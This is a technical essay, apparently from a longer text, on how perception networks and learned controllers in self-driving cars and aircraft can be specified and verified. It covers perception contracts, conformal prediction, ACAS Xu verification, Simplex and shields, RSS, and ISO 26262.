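A program explored all the ways in which the aircraft, the controller and arbitrary estimates could interact, and marked the sequences that led to an error. From these it derived requirements such as the following. If the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right, the estimate must be one of

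- right of the line, pointing right
- right of the line, pointing straight ahead
- near the line, pointing right

Two of these three estimates are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. With this relaxed requirement, testers don't have to count the two harmless errors as failures. Developers could also use the requirement in training, which Păsăreanu and colleagues leave for future work.

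Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated an assumption that involves only the estimates, so a monitor can check it at run time without the ground truth. This depends on a simplified model in which the aircraft starts from a known position and each command has exactly one result, so the monitor can follow the aircraft's position from the commands alone. A real aircraft also responds to wind and tyre slip, so after a while many positions would be possible and the assumption would have to exclude more estimates. They acknowledge that there may be no sufficient assumption based on estimates alone.

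They then combined the monitor with error rates they had measured for TaxiNet on 11,108 images. The probability that the estimates break the assumption approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. If the aircraft stops whenever the monitor raises an alarm, it is safe in the model but will eventually stop.

The calculation handles finer divisions well. Increasing the number of distance ranges from three to 101 enlarged the combined model of controller and aircraft from 99 to 92,709 states, and the program still finished in 82 seconds. In both cases, the aircraft had only two quantities to estimate.

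### Traffic

A street has many more quantities, and their number changes from moment to moment. Perception returns a list of objects, so subtracting the estimate from the truth no longer makes sense. Engineers can extend the braking contract to lists:

if any obstacle in the car's path is closer than 42 m, the list must contain one closer than 45 m

This works because the controller reacts only to the nearest obstacle. The contract does not require perception to count or label obstacles correctly, and it can use the physical definition of an obstacle. But a controller that also predicts where pedestrians will walk needs a contract that covers their positions, speeds and labels, and an error in any of these may be harmless or dangerous depending on the others.

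The number of regions grows quickly as quantities are added. The 40 regions for lane keeping amount to about six divisions for each of two quantities. Ten road users, each described by two position coordinates, a speed and a direction, involve 40 quantities, and six divisions of each would give about 10³¹ regions. Engineers can avoid much of this growth by treating road users separately, but only where the controller's response to one does not depend on the others.

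Moving traffic also makes an invariant harder to find. If another driver cuts in 30 m ahead and stops, the invariant fails even with perfect estimates, so no contract on perception can prevent the failure. Engineers therefore have to assume limits on what other drivers do, and the proof does not apply when a driver exceeds them.

Rueß and Burton raise the same difficulty. A self-driving car shares the road with human drivers and with automated vehicles from other manufacturers, and no single manufacturer controls their combined behaviour. They write that engineers still know very little about how to construct sets of safe states systematically, and they present their backward calculation as an initial idea that needs testing on real systems. Engineers can already write the invariant and calculate the permitted error for lane keeping on a marked road or braking for a stationary obstacle, but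 for a busy junction they would first have to agree on what the other road users may do.

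## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Nobody can prove that a perception network meets its contract on every image, but engineers can measure how often it does. They then replace "always" with a probability. For a whole drive, the requirement becomes

Pr(the vehicle keeps its invariant throughout the drive) ≥ 1 − β

The probability is over everything that varies between drives, such as the starting position and the surroundings e. If β is 0.01, one drive in a hundred may break the invariant.

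### Images, drives and confidence

The failure rate per drive, β, differs from the error rate per image, which is the share of images for which the estimate breaks the contract, but people often confuse the two. Neither rate determines the other, because a drive contains thousands of images and many errors in them cause no harm.

Confidence is different again, because it describes the evidence. Suppose engineers test 300 drives and none fails. They can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a failure. The 95% is neither the share of safe drives nor the probability that this car is safe. The full claim has one probability inside another:

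Pr over tests [ Pr over drives (invariant kept) ≥ 0.99 ] ≥ 0.95

Testing more drives can raise either number, but it does not make the car any safer.

### Failure-free hours

The figure of 300 comes from the rule that n independent trials without a failure let engineers exclude failure rates above 3/n at 95% confidence. If each trial fails with probability p, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) for small p. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3.

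To show that a system fails less than once in 10⁸ hours, testers would need about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without a failure, or 34,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years. A software update restarts the count unless someone can show that the update does not affect the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no firm opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours.

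Road data can settle questions about more common events. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo employees, found that the company's driverless cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

Deaths are much rarer, at roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles on US roads, so human drivers would average less than one over 56.7 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing a lower rate would take about 230 million miles without a death. At an average of 20 mph, 56.7 million miles is about 2.8 million hours, or 1% of the 3 × 10⁸ hours needed for the stricter target. Fleet data also describe the whole vehicle, on the roads where it drove and with the software it had at the time, so they do not give an error rate for its perception.

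### Errors that come in runs

One test drive yields thousands of images, so testing a network on images appears to require far less driving than testing it on whole drives. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 1% of images, and the car crashes only if the network misses it ten times in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, far below any rate that a fleet could demonstrate.

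The multiplication assumes that misses are independent, but successive images show nearly the same scene in the same light. If low sun causes all the misses and lasts for the whole approach, the network misses the obstacle in every image on 1% of approaches and in none on the others. The error rate per image is still 1%, but the probability of a crash is also 1%.

Correlation between errors can also make a failure less likely. If a single error in 100 images were enough to cause a crash, independent errors at a rate of 1% would lead to a crash on 63% of approaches, compared with 1% in the low-sun case. Engineers can therefore infer little about the risk per drive from an error rate per image until they know how the errors cluster.

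Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to redundancy. Two programs that each fail once in 10⁴ hours would fail together once in 10⁸ hours only if their failures were independent, and showing independence would take as much testing as showing the original claim. The same problem applies to a camera and a radar with separate software.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a limit that a new error will probably not exceed. It works with any network and needs no formula for the distribution of errors. The procedure is:

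1. Collect n images with known ground truth that played no part in training, and calculate the network's error on each. This is the calibration set.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose α, the acceptable probability of a larger error, and take the error in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest overestimate of distance is 2.4 m, the next overestimate will be at most 2.4 m with at least 99% probability. The braking controller in the earlier example tolerates 3 m, so this limit would be tight enough.

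The new error can exceed the limit only if it is among the ten largest when sorted together with the 999 old ones. If it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, the chance of that is 10 in 1,000.

"Equally likely to take any place" is a precondition that statisticians call exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 errors must be equally probable. It fails if engineers calibrate in summer and the car drives in winter. It also fails for successive images from one drive, because observations at different time steps depend on one another, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Exchangeability does not appear in the formula for the limit, so a reader who sees only the result can easily overlook it.

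Like the error rates discussed earlier, the 99% is an average. The guarantee can hold even if the error exceeds the limit in every image with low sun, provided such images make up no more than 1% of the total.

A small α also requires a large calibration set. For α = 0.01, conformal prediction needs at least 99 errors in that set to give a finite limit. For α = 10⁻⁸ it needs about 10⁸, so it is limited by the same shortage of data as test driving.

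### Error limits that depend on the state

One way to cover a whole drive is to calculate a separate error limit for each time step and add up the probabilities of exceeding them. The probability of exceeding any of the limits during the drive is at most this sum, however the errors depend on one another. But if a drive has 90 steps and α is 0.05, each step is allowed only a 0.056% chance of exceeding its limit, which requires at least 1,799 calibration drives and produces very loose limits.

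Another way is to record only the largest error on each calibration drive and apply the sorting rule to those maximums. Errors within a drive can then cluster in any way, as long as whole drives are exchangeable. The drawback is that a single limit has to cover the worst moment of almost every drive.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, reduce this drawback by setting separate error limits for different vehicle states. Perception error often depends on the state, for example because fast movement blurs images. They divide the possible states into M regions, record each drive's largest error in each region, and calculate a limit for each region with α/M in place of α. The M allowed failure probabilities add up to α, so all the limits hold at once on at least a fraction 1 − α of drives.

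Waite and colleagues tested this on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A network estimated the car's position from a blurred image, and the controller received the true speed. They set α = 0.05 and simulated 4,000 drives, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the limits and 2,000 for testing. A program called Verisig then calculated every position the car could reach over 90 steps if the errors stayed within the limits.

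| Error limit | Widest range of possible positions | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A limit for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| A limit for each of seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The track is 1.8 units long, so a single limit leaves the car's position uncertain across about half of it. In the later paper, Geng and colleagues gave the time-step method more drives for tuning, which reduced its widest range to 0.177 and the advantage of using regions from a half to about a third.

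In that paper, the errors stayed within the regional limits on 94.7% to 96.1% of the 2,000 test drives, depending on the settings. Sampling variation can easily explain the results that fell slightly below the 95% target.

Waite and colleagues present the results on blurred images as evidence that the method can handle unfamiliar conditions, because the network had not trained on such images. But the calibration drives had the same blur as the test drives, so the error limits already accounted for it. If blur appeared only after calibration, the guarantee would no longer apply. Changing the controller would also require new calibration drives, because the car would pass through different states.

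### Choosing a command for several possible states

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible states instead of a limit on error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with a shield, a program that restricts which commands a controller may give.

The researchers had a simulated wheeled robot, in place of an aircraft, follow the centre line of a taxiway. A network classified camera images into 15 states, each combining one of five ranges of distance from the line with one of three ranges of heading. The researchers collected 5,500 images and set aside 15% for calibration. They adjusted the network to return a set of states that contains the true one with a probability of 95%, 99% or 99.5%.

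For each state, the shield permits a command (left, right or straight on) only if the risk of failure within the next five steps is at most λ, assuming the best possible commands afterwards. Failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. When the network returns several states, the shield permits only the commands that are acceptable in all of them:

permitted(set) = the commands permitted in every state of the set

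If the robot could be near either the left or the right edge, there may be no such command, which Scarbro and colleagues call being stuck. Miao and colleagues' method would act on the riskiest state in this case, but the shield leaves the controller without a command, so engineers need a fallback such as stopping or alerting a person.

Scarbro and colleagues calculated the results for up to 30 steps. The sets generally lowered the probability of failure, compared with a shield that relied on a single estimate. At the 95% level, the robot seldom got stuck and completed its run more often than with the single-estimate shield. At higher levels, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

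The theorem applies only when perception is perfect. If the robot never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting tested, this bound is 96% after 30 steps, so it rules out very little.

They leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work, partly because the shield disturbs the calibration. The shield changes the robot's commands and therefore the states it visits, so the images no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration set. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in use, recalibrating and repeating, but they have not tested whether this process converges.

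### A learned contract for landing a drone

In *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a small network to calculate how far off a drone's vision system might be. The vision system estimates the position of a landing pad from a printed marker. For each estimate, the network returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position with high probability. The drone lands only if the ellipsoid fits into a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. Otherwise, it moves and measures again.

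Sun and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 measurements and penalised large ellipsoids, since one that filled the whole room would always contain the pad but would not help locate it. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the pad is outside the ellipsoid. One term of the bound is a constant times √(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters and N the number of samples. With p roughly 11,000, the square root is about 1.5. Unless the constant is small, the bound exceeds 100%, and the measured rates are better evidence.

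In new flights, the pad was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. This doesn't quite fit the paper's figure of about 300 measurements per test, since one miss in 300 would be 0.33%, but misses were clearly rare. When the researchers enlarged the camera's buffer, which delays the images, the rate rose to 11.05%, although the network and the vision software had not changed.

The drone landed safely on all ten attempts. An otherwise identical program that trusted every estimate failed on nine of ten. However, ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

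### A Markov model with ranges of probabilities

Peper and colleagues calculate β for the complete driving loop and state two kinds of confidence separately. They also use mountain car, with random noise added to the images. They divide the car's positions and speeds into 1,008 cells, place the car in each cell, collect 100 position estimates and count how often each size of error occurs.

These counts give a range for each probability. For example, if an error occurs in 7 of 100 images, its true probability is between about 3% and 14% at 95% confidence. The researchers combine the ranges with the known controller and equations of motion to build an interval Markov model. For each cell, the model lists the cells that the car can reach in one step and gives each a range of probabilities, instead of the single number used in an ordinary Markov model.

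A program called PRISM then finds the least favourable probabilities within the ranges and calculates the chance of success, which here means reaching position 0.45 within 200 steps. That chance was at least 0.9991 both from position 0.2 at speed 0.07 and from position 0.3 at speed 0.06, so β is at most 0.0009. Both starting points are close to the goal, and the car needs only three or four steps to reach it, so these results do not cover the hard part of the task, in which the car first has to roll backwards.

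The guarantee has the nested form described earlier. With confidence 1 − α in the measured ranges, the car succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. The published algorithm adjusts α for the number of error sizes within a cell, but apparently not for the number of cells. The confidence that all the ranges are correct at once may therefore be lower than stated.

The calculated probability also depends on the size of the cells. In a second task, a simulated agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The guaranteed success rate was 0.036 with cells 1 unit wide and 0.9998 with cells half as wide. A low guarantee may therefore result from a coarse grid rather than a dangerous system.

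A further number, 1 − γ, measures confidence that the model still fits in a new environment. For each cell, it is the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. Peper and colleagues report the median over all cells. For the waypoint task, the median was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets from the original environment. It was 0 in ten data sets with strongly biased estimates, where the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

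The median therefore works as an alarm for large changes. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not tell whether the old model still applied, and engineers would most need an answer in those cases. For mountain car, they checked the model only against new drives with the original noise level.

The median is also not the probability that the whole model fits, because that requires every cell to fit at once, which cannot be more likely than a fit in the worst cell. Peper and colleagues' theorem about new environments requires the whole model to fit, so the reported medians do not satisfy its condition.

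The model also assumes that the surroundings e are independent from one step to the next, and this assumption matters more on the road. It is reasonable for random pixel noise, but low sun lasts for minutes, and a network that misreads one image because of it will probably misread the next in the same way. The model can then badly underestimate the probability of a long run of errors. The results that Scarbro and colleagues calculated for their shield depend on a similar assumption.

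### Postconditions about many drives

A classical postcondition applies to every run that starts with the precondition true, so one wrong result disproves it. But a single crash does not disprove a guarantee that allows one drive in 20 to fail. This also makes Meyer's rule for assigning blame harder to apply, because a broken invariant on one drive may be one of the permitted failures, and engineers can tell whether it is only by looking at many drives.

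Computer scientists have extended Hoare's rules to programs that draw random numbers, and they can prove, for example, that such a program returns the right answer with probability at least 3/4. These proofs use the distribution of the random numbers, which the program's text defines. The obstacle for vehicle software is that its inputs depend on weather and traffic, whose distribution engineers know only from samples.

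The statements still have the form of a contract. The precondition is that a drive comes from the same distribution as the calibration drives, and the postcondition is a limit on the probability of failure. Engineers can chain such contracts. If perception stays within its error limits on at least 99% of drives and the brakes perform as specified on at least 99%, both conditions hold on at least 98%.

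These guarantees are postconditions about a population of drives, and they can help a manufacturer decide whether to release a fleet. They are much weaker for a single drive, because the limit applies only on average and the car cannot check from that drive whether the precondition holds.

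## Learned controllers and the verified checks placed around them

A controller that receives distances and speeds instead of images is much easier to specify than a perception component. Its inputs have units, so an engineer can write the precondition as a list of inequalities and the postcondition as a condition on the command. Neither requires a definition of a pedestrian. The controller's network may be as hard to interpret as any other, but a verifier can check it directly against such a contract.

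### ACAS Xu

Researchers' standard example comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which advises a turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It receives five numbers:

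- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The network has 300 ReLUs and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

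In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third is

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

When the intruder is about 460 to 550 m away, almost directly ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, and both are moving at more than 290 m/s, the network must not advise that there is no conflict.

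Every term in the property is exact, but the property is easy to satisfy because any of the four turns is enough, even a weak one. The aircraft are also closing at more than 590 m/s, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn of 3° per second would move the turning aircraft only about 7 m sideways in that time. A network that warned of the intruder only at this range would satisfy the property but be nearly useless.

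Reluplex checked each of the ten properties on between one and 45 networks, making 171 cases in all. It proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in five. The third property held for all 42 networks tested, and each proof took about 11 minutes on average. Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the second property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. According to the paper, this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The fault was therefore in the property, which shows that even when exact inputs make a specification easy to write, someone still has to check whether it expresses what the engineers want.

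Verifiers now handle these networks routinely. The best tool in the 2025 competition decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems. In a sample of the individual results that Kaulen and colleagues list, successful runs took about one to 100 seconds. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example of the task in a commercial toolbox.

### Making a contract survive repetition

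Advice that satisfies a safety property at each moment may still not keep the aircraft safe over a whole flight. Suppose a network alternates between "weak left" and "weak right" every second. Each piece of advice satisfies the third property, but the aircraft keeps flying almost straight at the intruder. Hoare's loop rule requires each pass to restore the condition that the next pass relies on, but the ACAS Xu properties do not require this.

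Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use a small example in which the contract does restore it. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. At each time step, a network N receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position across the road, x₀ and x₁, and the car adds the network's output to its sideways velocity. The contract is

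if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The network may therefore differ from the simple formula x₁ − 2x₀ by less than 1.25. The proof also assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per step and that no reading is wrong by more than 0.25. If we substitute the formula into the equations of motion, the car's earlier positions and velocities cancel, which leaves

next position = change in wind − 2 · (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + (network's difference from the formula)

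The size of this sum is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading is then less than 3.25, so the network's precondition holds again. A car that starts in the centre in still air therefore always stays within 3 units of the centre, whatever else the network does. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in four proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof, and used a neural-network verifier to check the network's contract.

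### Following the loop forwards

If nobody has found an invariant, a program can calculate which states the vehicle can reach. Closed-loop reachability takes a set of possible starting states and bounds the network's commands over that set. It then calculates every state the vehicle could be in one control period later, and repeats from that new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the time covered. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess grows with each step.

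*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems. One problem is a neural-network cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front is 79 to 100 m ahead when it starts to brake at about 2 m/s², and the controller must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance its own car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

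The proof covers five seconds. By the equations in the benchmark, the car in front is then still moving at about 23 m/s and would need roughly another 11 seconds to stop. The guarantee therefore ends in the middle of the emergency. The other problems have similar limits:

| Problem | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drone rising to a set height | 5 s | two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes; one could not decide |
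| Advice on climbing and descending (VerticalCAS) | 10 s | safe for some starting climb rates, unsafe for others |
| Spacecraft docking below a speed limit | 40 s | neither of two tools could decide |

In the VerticalCAS problem, the pilot may respond to each piece of advice with any of several accelerations, and the specification covers all of them. The tools analyzed one rule at a time, such as always choosing the middle value, so each proof covers only a pilot who follows that rule.

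A modelling choice can also change the result of a verification. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range, under the rule that the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool assumed the controller acts continuously and found a violation.

The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and the verdicts are almost the same as in 2025. The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

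### Staying inside a verified envelope

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives guarantees that hold for unlimited time. Differential dynamic logic is related to Hoare's logic, but its programs can contain differential equations, so a proof can cover the vehicle's motion between two commands. Engineers use it to prove the safety of a control envelope, which gives a set of permitted commands for each state and leaves the choice among them open.

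In the earlier braking example, the invariant was d ≥ v²/10. An envelope could always permit full braking, and permit holding the speed when d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1·v. If these are the only two commands, the network has to satisfy

for every d and v with v²/10 ≤ d < v²/10 + 0.1·v, the network brakes fully

At 20 m/s, this condition applies to distances from 40 m to just under 42 m. It covers a single decision, so a neural-network verifier can check it without a model of the car's motion. The proof about the envelope then extends the result to a drive of any length.

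Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the term v² directly. Teuber and colleagues enclose such nonlinear terms between straight lines, run a standard verifier, and check any apparent counterexample against the original formula.

They applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each, one for each previous piece of advice. They proved two networks safe for intruders in level flight, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", though the proofs leave out the advice "clear of conflict". The other six were unsafe. In one case, the network first advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then a descent at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide. For climbing or descending intruders, they also found counterexamples to the two networks proved safe for level flight.

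Another of their networks steered a simulated Zeppelin in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range. Unlikely gusts caused the failures, so ordinary test flights could easily have missed them.

### Overruling the network

An unsafe network can still be useful if a program intercepts its unsafe commands. Lui Sha described such a design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller, a simple verified fallback and a condition for switching between them. For the braking car, let u be the acceleration that a network proposes for the next 0.1 seconds:

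```
v_next := v + 0.1·u
d_next := d − 0.1·v − 0.005·u
if d_next ≥ v_next² / 10 then
    apply u
else
    brake fully
```

At 20 m/s and 42.5 m from the obstacle, the program lets the network hold the vehicle's speed but not accelerate at 2 m/s². Both branches of the program preserve the invariant, so the same proof holds for every network, regardless of its size or how badly it was trained. This is the main advantage over verifying the network itself.

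The fallback must be able to keep the vehicle safe from any state in which it may have to take over. A car can usually do this by braking, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) suggest using a manoeuvre that minimises risk or a human who takes over as the fallback. They accept that a fallback may break lesser rules, such as a parking ban. A human who has not been watching the road needs several seconds to take over, so the program would have to switch that much earlier.

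A shield, like the one on the taxiing robot, intervenes less because it lets the network choose among the permitted commands. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed using shields during training too, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Neither design makes a poor network drive well, since the car brakes repeatedly if the network keeps proposing unsafe commands.

### A safe distance in traffic

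The braking program assumes a stationary obstacle. For a moving car ahead, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its minimum distance between two cars in one lane is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is now the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B from the start. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the front car needs.

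Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m

If the gap falls below this value, the rear car must brake at b or harder. The formula thus acts as a precondition for that braking. The required distance depends heavily on the chosen values. If the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the distance rises to about 40 m.

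RSS has further rules for sideways distance, right of way and hidden areas. A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash, although another driver may still hit it. Some assumption about other road users is unavoidable. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, call the problem of guaranteeing one vehicle's behaviour without such assumptions "ill-posed". They propose giving each vehicle explicit assumptions and obligations, which also help to settle who is to blame, as in Meyer's contracts.

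Braking avoids a collision but may prevent a car from getting where it needs to go. A car with a fault may have to cross a lane of traffic to reach the hard shoulder, and if it brakes whenever another car is near, it may never get there. Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues address this in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022). They extend the Hoare triple with a fourth part:

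{A} α {B} : S

If A holds at the start, the manoeuvre α finishes with B true, and the safety condition S holds at every moment in between. An ordinary triple covers only the start and end states, but a car can crash at any point during the manoeuvre.

To derive a driving rule, Hasuo and colleagues divide the manoeuvre into stages such as changing lane and stopping, and work backwards from the goal. The car may begin the manoeuvre when the precondition of the first stage holds. The proved rule applies to one kind of situation, so engineers need a new derivation for each kind they want to cover.

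### When the object is missing

All these methods take positions and speeds as given, which is the most serious objection to relying on them. The crosswind proof allows a sensor error of 0.25. If the error can reach 0.5, the sum in the proof rises to 3.75 and the car may leave a road that extends 3 units to each side. Engineers can add a margin for errors of limited size, but no margin makes up for a missing object. If perception misses a stationary lorry, the braking program receives an infinite d and approves every command until the impact, and the RSS formula cannot be applied because no front car has been detected.

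The check and the learned controller usually receive the same perception estimate, so an error in it affects both. A verified check therefore protects the car from control errors, but not from the perception errors that Fremont and colleagues consider beyond existing verification methods.

Engineers can give the check its own sensor, such as a radar with separate software. Butler and Finelli's warning about assuming independent failures applies here, but partial independence is still valuable. If the camera misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10⁴ hours and the radar also misses it in 1% of those cases, both miss it only once in 10⁶ hours. Measuring that 1% is difficult because it requires observing many camera misses.

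Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle causes more false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, the car brakes without cause about once in 50 hours. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove most of these false alarms, but the car would again miss obstacles that only one sensor detects.

Another reply is to make the check's perception simple enough for engineers to specify. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues use a lidar program that groups laser points by their geometry, without training or object classes. They analyse which obstacles it can detect and use the program to trigger emergency braking when the main perception system misses one.

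For example, suppose a lidar sends out beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. At 55 m the beams are about 19 cm and 38 cm apart, so at least four of them hit an upright object 50 cm wide and 1 m tall. A program that reports every group of four points will find the object, provided the beams reflect back to the sensor, which engineers can test on different materials. However, a plank 15 cm high can lie between two rows of beams and be missed.

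Such a check also needs the speeds of objects ahead. It could treat them all as stationary, but the required gap in the RSS example would then rise from 29 m to 54 m, which is too much for ordinary traffic. Radar can reduce this problem because it measures approach speed directly. Neither sensor can detect that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

The class-free check is the stronger of the two replies. It replaces an unprovable statement about images with a testable physical assumption, and it still works when the camera network has never encountered the type of object in front of the car. It cannot replace the main perception system, because it protects mainly against obstacles already in the car's path, and false alarms limit how readily it can brake.

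### End-to-end networks

For an end-to-end network N, whose output may be a command or a planned path, the contract could be

for every safe state s and permitted surroundings e: N(g(s, e)) is in permitted(s)

where permitted(s) is the set of commands that a verified envelope allows in state s. This is in one respect less demanding than a contract on perception, because the network need not estimate anything correctly as long as it drives safely. As with a perception contract, engineers can test it where they know s but cannot prove it for real roads. The CARLA steering study avoided the true state by comparing a network with its own output in clear weather, but that comparison does not show that the clear-weather steering was right.

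A further problem is that a moving car has no estimate of s, so it cannot evaluate permitted(s). It can still limit the command itself, for example by restricting sudden steering, but this kind of limit does not prevent the car from steering smoothly into a lorry.

Tesla described version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in 2024, as a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code. Nissan has announced driver assistance for its 2027 financial year based on software from Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving. In both cases, a human driver remains responsible for taking over, and so serves as both the switching condition and the fallback, neither of which anyone can verify.

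Nvidia took a different approach for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, announced in January 2026. The company says an end-to-end network does the main driving while a conventional system with its own safety checks runs in parallel. This resembles Simplex. It also brings back the separate perception component that an end-to-end design was supposed to make unnecessary. That component can be simpler because it only has to recognise when a planned path is dangerous, but if it also fails to detect the lorry, it will not intervene.

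Developers can also train the network to output both the planned path and a list of the objects it has found. A check can then compare the path with the list, but nothing guarantees that the network based its path on those objects. The two outputs usually share most of the network's layers, so an object missing from the list may well have had no effect on the path.

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) consider end-to-end networks trained by trial and error difficult to certify, so in *VISION-SLS* they first reduce each image to a few numbers, using a pretrained vision network and a learned projection. They measure bounds on how far these numbers can differ from the values a model predicts for the true state, then calculate a controller that satisfies its constraints for every error within those bounds. They tested the method on a simulated car and drone, and on a small wheeled robot. The guarantee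 applies only while the measured bounds hold, so it has the same weakness as a perception contract fitted to samples.

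## What vehicle safety standards accept in place of a complete specification

A manufacturer that cannot prove a postcondition for its pedestrian detector still has to justify putting the car on the road, and safety standards describe the evidence it should collect. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It does not require proofs, even for ordinary software, but it does require developers to write down requirements, and nobody can write a complete set for perception.

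### From a hazard to a software unit

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 begin with hazards, such as failing to brake for an obstacle. For each hazard they write a safety goal, which they refine into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements on hardware and individual software units. They check each level of requirements against the one above it. They test single units first and work up to the whole vehicle.

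In an emergency braking system, one software unit might calculate the stopping distance from the speed, and its specification is a formula. Another has to report every pedestrian in the car's path. If that unit is a trained network, the system's requirements can't be refined into a precise specification for it.

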